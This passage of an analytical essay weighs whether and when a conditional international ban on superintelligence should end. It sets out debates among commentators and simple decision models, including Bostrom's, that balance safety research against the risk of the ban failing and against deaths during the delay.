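Scher and colleagues describe their conditions as possibilities still open to debate. Their evidence test is more demanding than a survey of opinion because it requires a record of success, but researchers could build that record only on systems weaker than ASI. Under the statement, scientists have to judge whether people *will* act safely, which depends on the builders as well as the method. Neither text specifies how many scientists have to agree or who counts as one. Scientists are not close to consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, who had published at leading AI conferences, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

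Zvi Mowshowitz signed the statement and discusses it on his blog, thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A reader commented there that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the statement's conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. That suspicion is probably unfair to the signatories, but the conditions could have that effect even if the signatories didn't intend it.

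A stricter test is also not necessarily safer, because the ban might fail before any ASI passes it. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that governments correctly approve a safe ASI, a 1% chance that they mistakenly approve a dangerous one, and a 1% chance that the ban fails. The wait then ends in a correct approval about half the time. A stricter test that prevented every mistaken approval but halved the chance of a correct one would do no better. If the ban had a 2% chance of failing each year, the stricter test would do worse, with a 33% chance of ending in a correct approval instead of 40%. Carlsmith likewise warns against demanding a formal proof or near-total consensus, because other dangers continue while people wait.

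### Whether anyone can show that ASI is safe without building it

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, thinks a conditional ban would defeat itself. He debated the October statement with FLI co-founder Max Tegmark in *Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Ball argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. "You have to actually build the thing to some extent", he said, and then study it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, could do that, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him as calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

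Ball objects specifically to the exit condition. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was a compromise to win over people like Ball.

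Tegmark replied that in other industries, governments already require evidence of safety before construction. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He would put the same burden on AI companies and let them decide how to meet it. An ASI that met the reactor standard would have about a 1% chance of failing in a century.

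Ball answered that regulators check specific claims about an aeroplane's parts, such as what the turbine blades are made of, and do not ask anyone to prove that it will never crash. He thinks it would be very hard to write a similar list of claims for an AI that people can use for almost anything, and that good standards come from years of experience with a technology. Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for cars and fire, but said it stops being a good strategy once a single mistake could be too many, as with hydrogen bombs.

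Ball is right that the reactor comparison does not work yet. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown because they understand the physics and can test parts separately, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI will behave. A ban is supposed to give people time to develop one, among other things. Mowshowitz doubts that anybody could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, which is also what Tegmark's reactor standard requires.

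People could also build "to some extent" without building an ASI. Under the step-by-step restraints Carlsmith prefers, experience at one level of capability could inform the decision about the next. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on small models still worked on models several times larger, which gives this approach some support. But their larger models were far weaker than an ASI, and however many levels there were, the last step would be to a system nobody had tested. Someone would also have to run the projects, so Ball's worry about a monopoly would remain.

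The difficulty Ball describes also exists without a ban. If nobody can show that an ASI is safe before building it, a company that builds one next year cannot show it either. Ball can accept this because he thinks the danger is small. He put the chance of doom at 0.01% in the debate, although he later wrote that he made the number up on the spot. Anyone who agrees with him about testing but thinks the danger is much greater is in nearly the same position as Yampolskiy, with a ban that never becomes safe to lift and will eventually fail.

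## How to decide when waiting should end

Even if nobody can prove that an ASI is safe, the governments behind a ban still have to decide how long to keep waiting. Each extra year gives researchers time to make a launch safer, but the ban might also fail during that year. A simple model can only illustrate this tradeoff, because nobody has measured its inputs.

### Balancing safety research against the ban's failure

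Suppose a ban fails at a constant rate of h a year, and a failed ban ends in catastrophe with probability c. Governments can also lift the ban themselves and let someone launch an ASI under supervision. If they do this after t years, the launch has a risk of catastrophe of r₀e^(−gt), where r₀ is the risk of launching today and g is the rate at which safety research lowers it. The total risk of planning to wait t years is

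P(t) = c × (1 − e^(−ht)) + e^(−ht) × r₀e^(−gt)

because the ban may fail before the planned launch, or it may last until then and the launch may go wrong.

To find the best t, call the current launch risk r and consider one more year of waiting. Research lowers the launch risk by about g × r. But there is a chance h that the ban fails during the year, and people then face a risk of c instead of r, which costs h × (c − r) on average. Waiting should end when the gain has fallen to the size of the cost:

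g × r = h × (c − r), so r = c × h / (h + g)

Setting the derivative of P(t) to zero gives the same answer.

Suppose launching today has a 50% risk of catastrophe, research cuts that risk by 5% of its current level each year, and every failed ban is catastrophic. If the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, governments should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 16.7%, which takes about 22 years. The ban has an 80% chance of lasting that long, and the total risk of catastrophe, from either a failed ban or the launch, is 33% instead of 50%. If the ban has a 5% chance of failing each year, governments should launch when the risk is 50%, which it already is, so waiting gains nothing. If the yearly chance of failure is 1% but only 70% of failed bans are catastrophic, governments should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is 11.7%.

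| Ban's yearly hazard | Best wait if all failed bans are catastrophic | Total risk | Best wait if 70% are | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34 years | 23% | 41 years | 18% |
| 1% | 22 years | 33% | 29 years | 26% |
| 2% | 11 years | 43% | 18 years | 35% |
| 5% | None | 50% | 7 years | 46% |
| 7% | None | 50% | 4 years | 48% |

Waiting achieves almost nothing if the ban has a 7% hazard, which is roughly the rate at which new countries have built nuclear weapons since 1970. Waiting is more worthwhile if an immediate launch is more dangerous. With a 90% launch risk, even a ban with a 5% hazard is worth keeping for about twelve years, because people have less to lose if the ban fails.

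The rule also works if the hazard rises over time, as it probably would. Governments then have to apply it with each year's hazard, so the launch risk they should accept rises too. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and grows by 20% a year, the wait in the main example ends after about fifteen years, when the launch risk is 24%.

Damon Binder published a similar model in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighs the background risk of extinction against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, and waiting should end when the proportional gain in safety each year equals the background hazard. The 22-year example meets this condition. The launch risk is then 16.7%, so the chance of a good launch is 83.3%. Research is raising that chance by 0.83 percentage points a year, which is 1% of 83.3% and therefore equal to the ban's hazard.

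Binder's hazard comes from dangers that a safe ASI might prevent, such as engineered diseases, whereas the hazard here is that the ban fails. If both are present, adding a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes to the ban's 1% yearly risk of failure shortens the 22-year wait by about a year and a half. A government that mainly feared its own destruction might use a much higher background risk than humanity as a whole should, and would then launch ASI too early for everyone else.

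Both models count only the final outcome, which can lead to odd conclusions. Suppose safety never improves, every failed ban is catastrophic, and a deliberate launch has a 90% chance of disaster. Because the ban will eventually fail, launching immediately gives the best chance of a good final outcome, which is 10%. But a ban with a 1% annual risk of failure would first give people a century of ordinary life on average. The models give that century no value, though many people would sensibly prefer it.

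If safety never improves and *any* launch is fatal, the total risk is 100% whatever governments do. A ban then only delays the catastrophe, by an average of 1/h years, where h is the ban's hazard (its chance of failing in a given year). At a hazard of 7%, that is about 14 years. There is never a good time to lift such a ban, and the only way to gain more time is to lower its hazard.

The rule also holds c constant, which means that people who break the ban learn nothing from safety research. Suppose instead that violators use the published methods carelessly, so that their launch is always twice as risky as an official one. With the other numbers from the main example, the total risk then keeps falling towards about 17% for as long as governments wait. The only reasons to stop waiting would be the other harms of delay.

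### People who die during the delay

The greatest harm from waiting is that people keep dying. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In his 2026 paper, he takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people who already exist. That view underlies his comparison with heart surgery, in which a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first.

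His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it stopped ageing. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the promised medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

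Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. In the notation used above, he finds that they should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and m₁ is the chance after a successful one. Since m₁ is tiny, this is nearly the same as h / (h + g), with ordinary death in the place of a failed ban. The table gives some of his results.

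| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of these waits are in single digits. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless unless the danger is extreme. If the starting risk is 99% and safety never improves, people should never launch.

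The results depend on a simplification that makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom sets the death rate m₀ at a constant 2.5% a year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people die late in life, so far fewer would die during a delay of ten or twenty years than the model implies, and more would still have a chance at a longer life. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 1% is a fairer figure for the next two decades.

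This makes a large difference in the main example, where the starting risk is 50% and progress is 5% a year. The next table also includes the risk that the ban fails, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out, on the assumption that failure would kill everyone.

| What counts as a cost of waiting | Best wait if the ban never fails | Best wait if it fails at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at 2.5% a year | 9 years | 4 years |
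| Deaths at 1% a year | 23 years | 12 years |
| Only extinction | No limit | 22 years |

So someone who cares only about people now alive could still support a ban of about a decade. But the 1% figure is an average across people whose interests conflict. A healthy twenty-year-old loses little by waiting ten years, while an eighty-year-old may not live to see the launch. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that a policy giving priority to the worst-off should therefore shorten the wait.

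If people care 3% less about each successive year of life, centuries of extra life count for much less, and risking the next few decades looks worse. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, this discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero.

A medical breakthrough that did not need ASI would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, it might make sense to launch ASI in fifty years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models AI safety progress in great detail. The complaint is fair, particularly since a ban could still allow narrow medical AI.

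### Pausing late

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence and before anyone fully deploys it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before that system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will still work on it. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

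In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If people could also choose how soon to build the system, they should build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. These rates are assumptions, but they show why his advice is almost the opposite of a ban on building ASI, because a ban would prevent researchers from ever reaching the stage at which he expects them to learn the most.

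A late pause could be worthwhile even if it were very fragile. Suppose the agreement had a 30% chance of failing each year, and every failure was catastrophic. While research was reducing the launch risk at a rate of 70% a year, waiting would make sense if that risk was above about 20%. Once progress slowed to 25% a year, waiting would make sense only if the risk was above about 51%. Governments starting at a 50% risk should therefore keep the agreement in place for the first four months, while progress is fast, and then launch.

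Scher and colleagues reject waiting to pause. Developers who try to stop just before AI becomes dangerous may go too far, and by then some governments may have built secret facilities that inspectors would have to find. A rival that already had a dangerous system could also break the pause almost immediately by deploying it. Bostrom himself says that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for one company to pause alone. His plan to pause later is better if people can safely confine and study the finished system, but too late if they can't.

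Bostrom also models safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, they improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, sometimes by delaying the launch and sometimes by bringing it forward. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the average risk at launch, because people stop waiting once the results are good. A government should therefore commit to a test instead of a date, but only if it is willing to act on a bad result.

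Real pauses may turn out much worse than modelled ones, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Besides cheating, an overhang and totalitarian enforcement, he mentions that:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, so people refuse to pause later when it would help.
- An exemption for national security may push AI work into the military, with less openness and more interest in destructive uses.
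- If governments ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to the researchers who gave the warning.
- Badly designed rules may create paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
- A pause may cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is.
- The world stays exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, some of which more advanced AI could reduce.

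He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. The leaders in any given year may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks that competition would normally prevent this but that a single international body with wide discretion might keep postponing. A reader of the paper argued that the model leads to endless postponement, since running it again next year would give the same recommended wait. That is wrong for the simple version of the model, in which people wait until risk falls to a set level. If research has lowered the risk by next year, the remaining wait is shorter. The problem arises only if governments keep changing the target.

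Bostrom expects these problems to be worst under broad and lasting prohibitions, especially the danger that the ban becomes permanent. He is more hopeful about limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

### Future generations

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, predicted that people would use it informally as an argument for acceleration. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) later summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The statistician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, also reads the paper as an argument for acceleration,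 and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests the paper counts, and he fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

Kulveit mainly objects that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. This reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom leaves for a possible later analysis.

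Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objects more strongly. He argues that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answers that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more plausible view, but he thinks it describes governments' behaviour better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. In 2003 he showed that from an impersonal point of view, which also counts people who might exist in the future, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

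They also disagree about how much ordinary people care about future generations. Habryka cites nuclear waste rules that extend centuries ahead, while Bostrom points to the debts that governments leave to later generations. Another commenter cites a survey in which most people, when asked directly, did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. None of this shows that people are indifferent to extinction, and the person-affecting model requires complete indifference to anyone not yet born.

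The 97% threshold shows how much that assumption matters. A commenter compares two bargains. In one, there is a 97% chance that everybody dies and a 3% chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both, but the second is certain to leave survivors who can have descendants. The second would horrify almost everyone, so the commenter thinks they should reject the first as well. Bostrom responds that he never called a 97% risk acceptable, and that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up. He also thinks that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead, even if the expected results are the same.

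A reader who programmed Bostrom's basic model found that a little concern for later generations allows a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people now alive is eight months, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. If they are willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they can wait eleven years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

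That calculation assumes nothing goes wrong during the eleven years. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year and its failure would be fatal, the total risk of extinction falls only from about 19% to 16%. Waiting about eight years would minimize that risk. People who count future generations should therefore wait longer than Bostrom's selfish patient, but the symmetry objection still limits how long.

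*The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) studies a related choice. It extends a model by Chad Jones in which AI speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction, and adds the option to pause deployment to work on safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that had calculated the best pauses. After the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases. If a programming error can affect whether pausing is ever the best choice in a model, governments should be slow to base a decision on any single model, including the one in this section.

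### What nobody can observe

Nobody can observe h, g or r₀. A decade without detected violations may mean that the ban is strong or that someone is hiding well, and progress in fixing known faults may do little to lower the risk from an ASI. If an ASI launch goes wrong, nobody will be left to correct the risk estimate.

The people deciding may disagree about all three. The table shows three officials who apply the same rule and agree that every failed ban is catastrophic.

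| Official | Launch risk today | Yearly fall in that risk | Ban's hazard | Acceptable launch risk | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 10% | 2% | 16.7% | None |
| Moderate | 50% | 5% | 1% | 16.7% | 22 years |
| Pessimist | 95% | 2% | 1% | 33.3% | 52 years |

The optimist and the moderate agree on how much risk is acceptable but disagree about whether the risk is already that low. The pessimist would accept twice as much risk as either of them and still wants to wait the longest. An exit condition that sets only a maximum risk would not settle their dispute, because they would also need to agree on how to estimate the risk.

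Choosing slightly the wrong date adds little risk. In the main example, launching at any time between 15 and 30 years gives a total risk within about one percentage point of the lowest possible. Misjudging the ban's hazard adds much more. If governments wait 22 years because they think the hazard is 1%, and it is really 5%, the total risk is 72%, compared with 50% if they had launched immediately. If they launch immediately because they think the hazard is 5%, and it is really 1%, the total risk is 50%, when waiting could have reduced it to 33%. Finding out how well a ban is working may therefore be more useful than calculating the best date to end it.

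Repeated assessments also raise the chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose the true launch risk stays at 30%, but each yearly assessment has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly putting it below 16.7%. If governments launch after the first favourable result, they have a 65% chance of launching by mistake within ten years. Requiring several favourable results in a row, from teams that use different methods, would make this much less likely.

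The estimates would matter most in the situation Scher and colleagues foresee, when leaders have to weigh the risk from a covert project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building ASI themselves. Suppose that ten years into the main example, the launch risk has fallen to 30%. An intelligence agency then reports a secret project with a 20% chance of finishing within a year. If leaders carry on as planned, the total risk is about 41%, so launching their own ASI at 30% looks better. But if they have an 80% chance of stopping the project and then go back to waiting, the total risk is about 29%.

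With numbers that close, a leader who doubted the action would work might well choose to launch. The report might also be wrong, like the false story about an American weapons programme that a double agent gave the Soviet Union. Rivals would make the same calculation, and if each suspected the other was about to cancel the ban, both would have a reason to go first. The 30% would then be too low, because it applies to a careful launch, not a race.
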